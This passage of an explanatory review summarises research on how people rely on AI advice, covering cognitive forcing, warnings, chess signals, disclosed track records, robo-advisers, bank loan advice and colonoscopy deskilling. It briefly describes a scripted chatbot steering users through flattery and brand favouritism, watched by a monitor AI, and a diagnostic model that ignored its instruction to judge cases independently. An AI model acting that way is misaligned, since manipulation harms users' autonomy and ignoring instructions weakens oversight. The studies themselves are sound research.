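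When participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted by about 13 points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that matched both, and no adviser was consistently the favourite. The adviser's role had a larger effect. Participants rejected all three advisers 12 percent of the time when the task was to consult one, and 38 percent of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so these figures measure only what people said they would allow. In the chip game, too, more than twice as many players wanted the adviser as wanted the delegate. But an adviser's preferences can still influence people who keep the final say, as happened with the 50 analysts, who had the final say on every choice.

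## Experiments on designs meant to keep people thinking

People often follow AI advice they are free to reject, so researchers have tried changing when the advice appears, how much of it people see, and what people must do before they can accept it. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, the aim is to raise s without lowering r, so that people reject wrong advice more often but accept right advice as often as before.

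### Waiting, asking or answering first

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a professional's quick first judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice.

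The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then choose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers, but on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three kinds of cognitive forcing: they answered alone before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

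| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on them. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, a rough calculation suggests that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest by about 5 percentage points. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test that difference, and it could be due to chance.

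The three kinds of forcing had similar results. Participants found them no more difficult than seeing advice immediately, but rated the system as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They were slightly less keen to use it often, though that difference could be chance. People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, and might therefore widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient by 21 points among people who enjoy hard thinking and by 17 points among the rest. The difference was clearer when a correct answer also had to include the best substitute. People who enjoy hard thinking were nevertheless the ones who liked forcing less than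 immediate advice.

Making people click a button to see advice may affect how often they get advice more than how carefully they treat it. In the event-planning experiments from *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people asked for advice more often if they rated their own planning ability low or thought the AI was helpful. But those ratings didn't predict how much they relied on the advice they got. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describe a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with a lie-detection program. Only a minority of people chose to use it, but those who did almost always followed its judgment.

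### Who goes first in a diagnosis

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested the timing of AI advice with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 customised for diagnosis. The doctors worked through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group first wrote down their own diagnoses, evidence and next steps, using ordinary references such as PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which compared their answers with its own.

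Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after consulting the AI, so both arrangements seem to have helped. The difference between 85 and 82 percent could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the doctors who used the AI from the start scored about 9 points higher (p = 0.026).

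The AI did well on its own, though the paper reports its score as 87 percent in one place and 90 percent in another. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether answering first protects doctors from bad advice. It does suggest that answering first can hurt performance when the advice is good, possibly because doctors stick to a diagnosis once they have written it down.

The doctors' diagnoses may also have influenced the AI's analysis. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't. A doctor who missed something could then receive a second opinion biased towards the same mistake. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this influence can improve or worsen the AI's recommendations. An investor can avoid the problem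 by writing down her plan before she consults a chatbot and leaving the plan out of her question.

The doctors didn't seem to mind answering before they saw the AI's advice. Of those who answered first, 98 percent enjoyed using the tool, compared with 96 percent of those who saw the advice first. About 95 percent of each group said they would use it in their daily work. Answering first added about a minute per case, but that difference could be due to chance.

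### Questions and warnings along the way

An AI agent often shows its user a plan before it carries out a task, and people may approve the plan without examining it. Ghosh and colleagues tested two ways of making people examine the plan more closely. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted mistakes in three of the tasks. Before deciding whether the draft was ready, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. For example, a plan to summarise product reviews by sorting them by star rating assumes that the ratings match what customers wrote. Other participants had to consider what would change if a step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

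People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and people who answered the what-if questions did so most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from the people who did no exercise. Looking for assumptions didn't make people reject good drafts more often, and neither exercise detectably raised overall workload. Participants still rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

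A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, appears to contradict the first. The people who looked for assumptions were the least accurate group in this analysis, well below those who did no exercise. But all four groups rank in exactly the reverse of their order in the raw results, and the tasks with planted mistakes, which were harder in the raw results, appear easier. The researchers may have accidentally modelled wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, the second analysis would strengthen the case for asking about assumptions. As published, the results are too inconsistent to show whether asking about assumptions improves accuracy.

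Warnings require less effort from people. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a scripted chatbot. At set points it tried to steer their choices, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. For some participants, a separate AI program monitored the conversation and displayed a warning when it detected one of these tricks. Others also had to write a reply to the warning. Two more groups read a briefing on the tricks beforehand, and one of them also did a writing exercise.

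People with no protection followed the steered recommendations 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent for those who saw the warnings alone. The group that also had to write a reply didn't differ detectably from the unprotected group. The researchers suggest that writing may have used up attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message. But each group had only 30 people, so the experiment doesn't establish that writing was worse than the warning alone. The briefings didn't reliably change people's choices either.

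The people who saw the warnings followed the chatbot less but didn't report being more aware of manipulation. They may have chosen better without understanding what had influenced them, so the result is weaker evidence that the warnings protect autonomy. *AI Watchdog* also cautions that the monitor is a second source of persuasion, which a company with the wrong incentives could use to steer people. False alarms can also discourage people from taking good advice. The experiment didn't measure this effect, though the monitor agreed with the script on only about 80 percent of messages.

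### Flagging the moment or naming the move

An AI can also alert people to an important decision without recommending what to do. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared these alerts with direct recommendations among about 300 chess players from 55 countries. The players ranged from amateurs to elite professionals, and 36 had official master titles. Chess suits this comparison because computers play much better than people and can score every move.

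In some games, the AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them when a moment was critical but left them to find a move themselves. They also played games without any help.

Naming the best move improved that move the most, but on the moves that followed, players made more mistakes, took longer to decide and struggled to regain their rhythm. Flags improved the immediate move less but also improved later moves. Players did better with either kind of help than with none.

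When experts were told only that a move mattered, they got over 70 percent of the benefit they got from being told which move to play. Novices got less. An expert who knows that a move matters can often find a good one by thinking longer, but a novice may not know what to look for.

Poulidis and colleagues think that naming the move interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. The positions may also explain part of the effect. A strong program picks the move that is best if it also plays the moves that follow. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a person may not be able to play those moves, so the best move for the program may not be the best one for the person. They propose that the AI account for this when choosing what to recommend.

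The same problem can arise with investments. Suppose a portfolio would earn an investor 7 percent a year if she rebalanced it every month, but only 4 percent if she forgot. A simpler portfolio would earn 6 percent with no attention. A tool that assumes she will always rebalance will recommend the first portfolio, though a forgetful investor would do better with the second.

The chess experiment doesn't show whether flags protect people from bad advice, because the AI's signals were highly accurate. Flags leave more of the decision to people because they have to come up with the options themselves, but whoever chooses what to flag still has some influence. For example, a broker's app that flagged every large withdrawal but no large purchases could steer its customers without recommending any fund.

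### Building on a person's own reasoning

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the coach on an investment task. The 21 participants built a portfolio for an imaginary client, a rather cautious 40-year-old who planned to invest for about ten years. They chose from 31 exchange-traded funds, which are bought and sold like shares.

Each participant used two AI assistants. One, RecommendAI, suggested a set of funds. With the other, ExtendAI, participants first wrote down what they planned to change and why, and the assistant then added comments to their text in bold. If an investor wrote that she would buy a clean-energy fund to spread her risk, ExtendAI might add that the fund tends to fall at the same time as the technology fund she already owns.

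ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios. RecommendAI gave people more new ideas and required less mental effort. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred, and their preferences depended partly on their personality, expertise and how they liked to make decisions.

With 21 people, a slight difference between portfolios is weak evidence. Using an imaginary client also removed one of the main reasons to start from a person's own reasoning, because participants had no needs of their own to consider. An investor who writes her own plan can mention her roof. But comments on that plan may never introduce her to an option she left out, and recommendations seem to have an advantage there.

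Reicherts and colleagues describe a study of pilots in which the AI displayed relevant information and highlighted constraints at nearby airports instead of recommending one. The pilots accepted this kind of support more readily than recommendations and overrelied on it less. They decided faster when they had both this support and recommendations.

### Explanations and expressed uncertainty

An explanation can help people check advice, but it can also lead them to think checking is unnecessary. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen that one was missing. Few people caught the mistake when the advice and explanation appeared immediately. The forcing groups saw the same explanation and caught the mistake more often, so at least some people could use the information once they had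 a reason to look.

Explanations are more useful when the advice is easy to check. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest route through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. The AI suggested an answer with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The researchers expected a partial explanation to make people work out the rest themselves. It reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more. Anyone can check a route by adding up the distances, so a full explanation gives people something to verify.

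Medical images are harder to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Adding visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm.

The source of an explanation also matters. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was wrong half the time. For one group, ChatGPT wrote an explanation of each verdict after a separate program had reached it. These explanations weren't based on how the program worked, and ChatGPT could have written one for the opposite verdict just as easily. Yet people who read them did slightly better at this task. Weak arguments may have made bad verdicts easier to recognise, but the experiment can't confirm this.

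Showing the AI's confidence is another way to tell people when to check its advice. In the meal experiment, some participants saw the AI's confidence when it was uncertain, with no detectable effect. A confidence figure can help only if it tends to fall when the advice is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models can't yet express uncertainty reliably and usually sound confident. They describe designs that explain the alternatives when the AI's confidence is low and only its top answer when confidence is high. If the confidence figure is wrong, such a design would direct people's attention to the wrong cases.

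An AI can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians judged three cases alone, then six more with an AI. Some saw all its predictions, and others saw only a selection. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but it increased false negatives, where clinicians missed problems that were present. Perhaps some of them took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

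### Showing the AI's track record

A track record shows how often an AI has been right in the past, whereas a confidence figure applies to a single recommendation. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the effect of a track record using transcripts from a 1950s television quiz, *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it.

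The researchers created three AI advisers that were right 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. Each participant had one adviser, and only some participants learned its accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Effect on people's accuracy if they didn't know the AI's accuracy | Effect if they knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Fell below what they had achieved alone | No fall |
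| 40% | No reliable change | No improvement |
| 60% | Rose | Rose |

People relied on the best adviser about as much whether or not they knew its accuracy, but relied on the two weaker ones much less once they knew. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to people's expectations. Participants had assumed that the AI would spot liars about as well as the best adviser did, so the accuracy figures lowered their expectations only for the two weaker ones.

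Here, disclosure reduced the harm from bad advisers without making people reject a good one. But an overall accuracy figure can only help people decide how often to follow an AI, because it doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong.

How an AI's error rate is worded may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told people either how accurate a medical AI was or how likely it was to be wrong. Emphasising the risk of error did more to protect people from the AI's biases, even though "right 80 percent of the time" and "wrong 20 percent of the time" mean the same thing.

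A track record can also mislead an investor. A tool that is right about 80 percent of large funds may do much worse on small ones, and a broker can advertise only the years in which its tool did well.

### Raising the stakes

If people accept bad advice because they don't care enough about the answer, penalizing mistakes should help. Haduong and Smith paid participants a 50-cent bonus for each correct judgement about a hotel review. For some reviews, they also deducted 80 cents for each mistake. For others, participants earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds.

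The results didn't support the researchers' prediction that the threat of losing money would improve people's reliance. Without explanations, s fell by about 6 percentage points, and with ChatGPT's explanations, s fell by 8 points and r by 5, though these drops could be due to chance. The time limit reliably lowered accuracy. People with the limit rushed more than they had to, spending about 20 seconds on each review, compared with 30 in the other conditions.

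Marcoccia and colleagues, by contrast, found that paying people for right answers in the puzzle and film experiments made them more willing to override wrong advice. The difference may be due to the tasks. People can often solve a bat-and-ball puzzle if they think harder, but they do little better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so extra effort gives them little basis for overruling the AI. Haduong and Smith's participants were also already earning money for right answers before the researchers added the penalty. An investor using her own savings already has a strong incentive to choose well. More pressure won't help if she can't tell a good fund from a bad one, and a countdown on an offer may well make her choice worse.

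### Letting people adjust the output

The designs so far mostly address overreliance. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published a remedy for the opposite problem, which they had named algorithm aversion in 2015. They found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

Limiting how far people can adjust a tool's forecast limits how much accuracy their adjustments can lose. In the earlier example, the forecaster's typical error is 10 million dollars and her tool's is 5 million. If she may move the tool's forecast by up to 2 million in either direction, and always moves it by the full amount in a random direction, the typical error rises to the square root of 5² + 2², or about 5.4 million. That is slightly worse than the tool alone but much better than her own forecast, so the adjustment is worth allowing if she would otherwise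 refuse to use the tool.

The same limit prevents her from making the corrections that matter most. If she knows that a strike will reduce sales by 60 million dollars, being allowed to subtract 2 million is nearly useless. It might also make her feel in control of a forecast she can hardly change. A better rule might let her make small adjustments freely and large ones if she states a reason. She could then act on what she knows about the strike without replacing every forecast with her own.

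### The price of friction

The table compares the main designs by their effects on people's use of advice.

| Design | When the advice was wrong | When the advice was right | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, ask or answer first (Buçinca and colleagues) | People followed it less: 48%, down from 64% | Accuracy about 5 points lower (estimate) | Seemed more complex |
| Doctor answers before the AI (Everett and colleagues) | Not tested separately | 9 points lower on diagnosis and next steps than with the AI first | The AI may lean on the doctor's answer |
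| Questions about assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | No reliable gain over no questions | No reliable loss | Contradictory analyses |
| Warnings during a conversation (*AI Watchdog*) | People followed it less: 54%, down from 72% | Not tested | People didn't feel more aware |
| Flags instead of moves (Poulidis and colleagues) | Not tested | Smaller gain at once, better later moves | Less help to novices |
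| Known accuracy (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | Prevented harm from the worst adviser | Best adviser still helped | Doesn't identify bad recommendations |
| Penalty for mistakes (Haduong and Smith) | No reliable gain | No reliable gain | Adds pressure but no information |

Friction that leads people to reject bad advice can also lead them to reject good advice, so whether it improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, the AI was wrong on 25 of every 100 questions. With forcing, people got about 5 more of those 25 right and about 4 fewer of the other 75. If the AI had been wrong on only 5 in 100 and people had responded the same way, forcing would have added about 1 right answer and lost about 5. On these rough figures, forcing improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

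Even with a better AI, friction can be worthwhile if it prevents serious enough mistakes. When the AI is right 95 percent of the time, each mistake prevented would have to do about five times as much harm as each loss of good advice. A mistake about transferring an investor's whole pension might be that harmful, but one about a small monthly adjustment probably wouldn't be.

Friction can be unpopular even when it is worthwhile. Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. A company that adds a waiting period to its investment app may lose customers to a rival whose app needs only one tap. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to greatly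 improve the decision, but the system would have to predict which cases those are.

People could also choose when an app slows them down. An investor might set her app to ask for a written reason before any trade above $5,000. She knows better than the app which mistakes she couldn't afford, and a delay she chose is easier to reconcile with her autonomy than one a company imposes.

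## Evidence from banks, investment platforms, shops and hospitals

Most of the experiments so far lasted an hour or two, and few participants had much to lose. Field studies follow savers, merchants and doctors in their ordinary surroundings, where a bad decision can cost money or harm a patient. Many of them make the same kind of decision repeatedly, so researchers can also see whether advice changes their habits.

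These settings are realistic, but, as in the chip game, researchers usually can't control who follows the advice. An investor might sign up for an advice service just as she starts taking her pension seriously, in which case she would have improved her portfolio anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem if a firm lets them assign advice at random.

### A banker with the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran such an experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on more than a million past loans from a lending platform. The network estimated the chance of default from seven facts, including the size of the loan, the interest rate and the borrower's income. On loans it hadn't seen before, it correctly predicted whether the borrower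 would default 73 percent of the time. For each loan, the AI gave a risk rating on a seven-step scale and recommended either investing or not.

To produce the human version of the advice, 27 of the bank's advisers each judged ten loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and then judged the loans again. They could earn 10 euros for a correct recommendation. Their judgements moved towards the AI's, but their final recommendations differed from the AI's 30 percent of the time. Accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower when advisers had the final say, but this could be chance. Judging by the p-value, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 2. The advisers probably did no great harm, but there is no sign that they improved the advice.

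The researchers then recruited customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Each customer decided whether to invest 100 euros in each of ten loans, saw advice on all ten and decided again. At least one customer in ten would be paid according to how one of their decisions turned out. Some customers, chosen at random, learned that the advice came from an AI. Others learned that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI, and a third group heard only that it came from a banker. For each loan, both banker groups saw the advice that the bankers had given most often after consulting the AI.

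The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten loans. They disagreed on two, so the bankers, who had the final say, must have corrected one of the AI's mistakes and added one of their own.

On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave the same advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79 percent of the time if they thought a banker had been involved and 68 percent if they thought it came from the AI alone. Adjusting for customers' first decisions, age and other differences widened the gap to 15.5 percentage points. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who also knew about the AI.

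The adjusted figure depends on only four of the ten loans, the ones on which the AI and the bankers gave the same rating and recommendation. On the other six, the statistical model treats each version of the advice as a separate case, so it never compares customers who saw the AI's version with customers who saw the bankers' version.

Yang and colleagues also report that customers' final payoffs were about 45 percent higher when a banker was involved. They compared the logarithms of the payoffs, which give great weight to total losses, so customers didn't necessarily end up with 45 percent more money. If a loan in default pays nothing, and the banker's involvement saved customers from such a loss in 8 of every 100 decisions, this method would show a gain of about 45 percent, though customers would be only 8 euros better off per decision on average. The gain also depends on how a handful of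 loans turned out. If the advice on those loans had been wrong, the customers who followed it more often would have earned less.

### The banker as reassurance

Customers had little reason to think a banker made the advice more accurate. In a follow-up experiment online, Yang and colleagues gave 87 German speakers identical advice on the same ten loans and told them all their adviser was right about 70 percent of the time. Beforehand, participants had guessed that an AI would be about that accurate and that a banker working alone would be less accurate. Even so, they followed the advice about 7 percentage points more often when a banker was involved.

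Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker's involvement worked mainly by reassuring people. In the online experiment, it raised people's emotional trust in the adviser, especially if they had been unsure of their first decisions. At the bank, it raised the rate at which customers followed advice by 21 percentage points on riskier loans and 9 on safer ones. The researchers take this difference as a sign that people want reassurance most when they are uncertain.

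There is fairly good evidence that people followed the banker for reasons other than accuracy, but weaker evidence that emotional trust was the main reason. Accounting for emotional trust reduced the banker's effect online only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of it remains unexplained. The gap between riskier and safer loans could also be due to chance.

Reassurance makes people more likely to follow bad advice as well as good. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, partly to protect the public. In this experiment, human oversight barely changed the accuracy of the advice but made customers more willing to act on it. An investor whose bank tells her that "an adviser has reviewed this recommendation" has good reason to ask what the adviser changed and why.

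### Who gains from robo-advice

A robo-adviser is software that builds an investment portfolio from a person's answers about their goals and tolerance for risk. Some then manage the money themselves, which makes them delegates, while others only make recommendations.

*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) studied people who had managed their own investments before joining a large American robo-advising service. After joining, these investors held more index funds and fewer separate investments, paid lower fees and kept less of their money in their home market. These changes contributed to higher returns for the risk they took. An earlier version, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), attributes the improvement mainly to lower risk. People with little investment experience gained the most, along with those who had previously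 held a lot of cash or traded heavily.

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) found a similar divide among customers of an Indian brokerage who used a robo-adviser. Investors who had held too few different stocks to spread their risk bought more, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Investors who were already well diversified had less to gain.

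Both results are plausible, since someone with a poor portfolio has more room to improve it. But people often seek help when things are going unusually badly, and some would have recovered anyway. The Indian customers who adopted the service also traded more and had more money invested than those who didn't, so the groups weren't directly comparable.

In *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, Reher and Sokolinski (2024) studied a large American robo-adviser that cut the minimum amount needed to open an account. The cut gave many people access for reasons unrelated to their skill or enthusiasm, so those traits are less likely to explain the results. Middle-class investors joined in greater numbers, but poor investors did not. Using a model of what investors want from a portfolio, they estimate that the new customers were moderately better off, and that middle-aged investors gained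 about three times as much as millennials. These estimates describe the value of delegation to people who wanted it once they could afford it, so they don't show what would happen if a bank enrolled everybody.

### Savers who could ignore the alerts

Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a French robo-adviser that leaves more of the decision to its users. The software recommends a portfolio to employees who save through workplace plans. If an employee accepts, it emails her whenever her investments drift too far from the agreed mix. For example, if she agreed to hold 40 percent in shares and a falling market reduces that to 33 percent, the software recommends buying more shares. She can accept, do something else or ignore the email. The data come from the asset manager Amundi, where Brière works.

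By November 2018, about 647,000 employees had access to the service. Roughly 190,000 of them had started signing up, but fewer than 15,000, about 2 percent of those with access, had subscribed. Bianchi and Brière mainly compared subscribers with people who had started signing up and then declined, since both groups had shown some interest.

The service led subscribers to pay more attention to their savings. They logged in about 0.3 more times a month, when the average was once a month, and made roughly one extra change to their portfolios each year. However, they didn't make more changes on their own initiative, so there is little sign that they learned to rebalance without the service.

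People who subscribe may have just become more interested in their savings, which could explain the extra logins. Their response to alerts is harder to explain that way. Bianchi and Brière worked out when the software would have alerted people who declined it, and compared what they did at those times with what subscribers did after real alerts. The subscribers were 29 percentage points more likely to rebalance.

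Subscribers rebalanced after only 44 percent of alerts. The rate was 22.5 percent during the market falls of late 2018 and early 2020, compared with 48 percent at other times. When they did rebalance, they followed the software's recommendation about 85 percent of the time. They were selective mainly about whether to act, but account records don't show whether savers who did nothing had considered and rejected the alert or never opened the email.

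Subscribers' returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year relative to people who declined, partly because subscribers held more shares in a period when shares did well. Bianchi and Brière argue that the gain wasn't luck, because a standard model of expected returns gives a similar figure. But their model uses the markets' actual returns in those years. When they assumed constant expected returns, the gain shrank to between 0.5 and 1 percentage point.

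The researchers calculate that an extra 2.6 percentage points of return a year would add about 19,000 euros to the average saver's 34,811 euros over 17 years. An extra 0.5 to 1 point would add between 3,100 and 6,400 euros. Even the smallest of these gains is well above the service's fees, which would come to about 257 euros.

### What overriding cost

To find out whether control was expensive, Bianchi and Brière simulated what would have happened if the software had rebalanced subscribers' portfolios automatically after every alert. They also tracked people who had declined the service but whose portfolios were already close to what it recommended. Their figures imply these results for 10,000 euros invested from September 2017 to June 2021:

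| | Final value |
|---|---|
| Automatic rebalancing (simulated) | €11,285 |
| Subscribers, who could ignore the alerts | €11,261 |
| Similar savers who declined the service | €10,703 |

On average, keeping control cost subscribers 24 euros, but they still finished 558 euros ahead of similar savers who had declined to subscribe. The paper gives two different figures for the annual cost of control, 0.025 percent and 0.054 percent, and both are tiny.

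Results varied widely around this average, though. About one subscriber in ten lost at least 0.7 percentage points of return a year by keeping control, and another one in ten gained at least 1 point. Some of those who gained may have had good reasons to wait, but luck would also produce gains and losses, and the researchers judged each decision by its return over the following month. Age, sex and wealth did little to explain who rebalanced after an alert.

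Ge, Zheng, Tian and Liao (2021) studied investors on a lending platform who could use a robo-adviser to choose loans and adjust how much they relied on it. Investors who had suffered more defaults when choosing loans themselves were less likely to adopt the tool, though they seemed to need it most. Those who did adopt it tended to adjust their use according to its recent results, which often reduced their returns.

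Recent results are a poor guide to how well a tool works. Suppose a tool spreads an investor's money over batches of 50 loans, and each loan has a 4 percent chance of default. She should expect two defaults per batch, but about one batch in seven will have four or more by chance. If she uses the tool less after every such batch, she will keep cutting back on a tool that has not become any worse.

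If investors who perform poorly tend to avoid the lending tool, its users will look better than non-users even if the tool does nothing for them. This bias would run in the opposite direction from the one that arises when people choose to seek help in a crisis.

Kesavan and Kushwaha avoided that problem with a field experiment at a car parts retailer, published in 2020. A data-driven tool recommended which products to stock, and merchants could override it. Their overrides lowered profitability by nearly 6 percent overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products. This is probably because the tool has little sales history for a new product, so a merchant who talks to customers may know something that isn't yet in the data. The merchant's hunch probably adds little once the tool has years of sales to work from.

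In newer evidence from the German savings bank, professionals' overrides had no clear effect in either direction. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, so they had no private information. An investor who overrules a tool because she needs money for her roof does have such information, like the merchant with a new product, but one who overrules it because last month was bad is more like the investors on the lending platform.

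### Finding polyps without the AI

Professionals who work with AI every day might also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the video and mark possible growths on the screen. According to a review of 20 randomised trials, these systems raise the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma by about 8 percentage points.

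*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI was introduced.

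| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest doctors who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and less focused when it is off. An earlier laboratory study they cite found that doctors moved their eyes less while using such a system.

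The study had no comparison centres that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, as saying that a heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. Their total workload may not have risen as much as this suggests, though, because the count excludes the screening examinations they had stopped doing.

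The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Even on days when the AI was on, the detection rate was lower than before the AI was introduced, though that difference could be chance. If the patients had been similar and the AI had worked as well as in the trials, the rate on those days should have been about 36 percent, but it was 25 percent. A change in patients or a general decline in doctors' attention would lower detection whether the AI was on or off, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The researchers also had no records of how long doctors spent looking.

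Budzyń and colleagues also caution that detection rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start, which could be partly because unusually high rates tend to drop back. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided, but doctors who had only become less watchful could still find the adenomas if they looked as carefully as before. Chess players also made more mistakes right after an AI had named a move for them, and a loss of skill is very unlikely to explain that.

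### After the AI was removed

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the effect lasts. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI system, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

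| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but made no detectable difference to the experienced ones. After the AI was removed, neither group performed reliably better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may appear while doctors still use AI on other days and fade once they no longer have it.

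Their results don't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, but not a relative fall as large as the main Polish estimate. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary practice during the average of about 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. The measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which doctors may be most likely to miss when they stop looking carefully.

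Pedersen and colleagues describe another recent study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after an AI system was introduced. That study lasted three years, so normal improvement could again have masked a decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, searched for direct evidence that AI erodes clinical skills and found it only in the Polish study.

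Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI for set periods in random order. Researchers could also test whether doctors who use AI daily have lost ability or attention by asking them to review recorded examinations without AI and paying them for every adenoma they find. If the doctors did as well as they had before they started using AI, they would need help staying alert on days without it. If they did worse even when trying hard, they would need regular practice.

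## Deployed chatbots: conversation records, user reports and developers' rules

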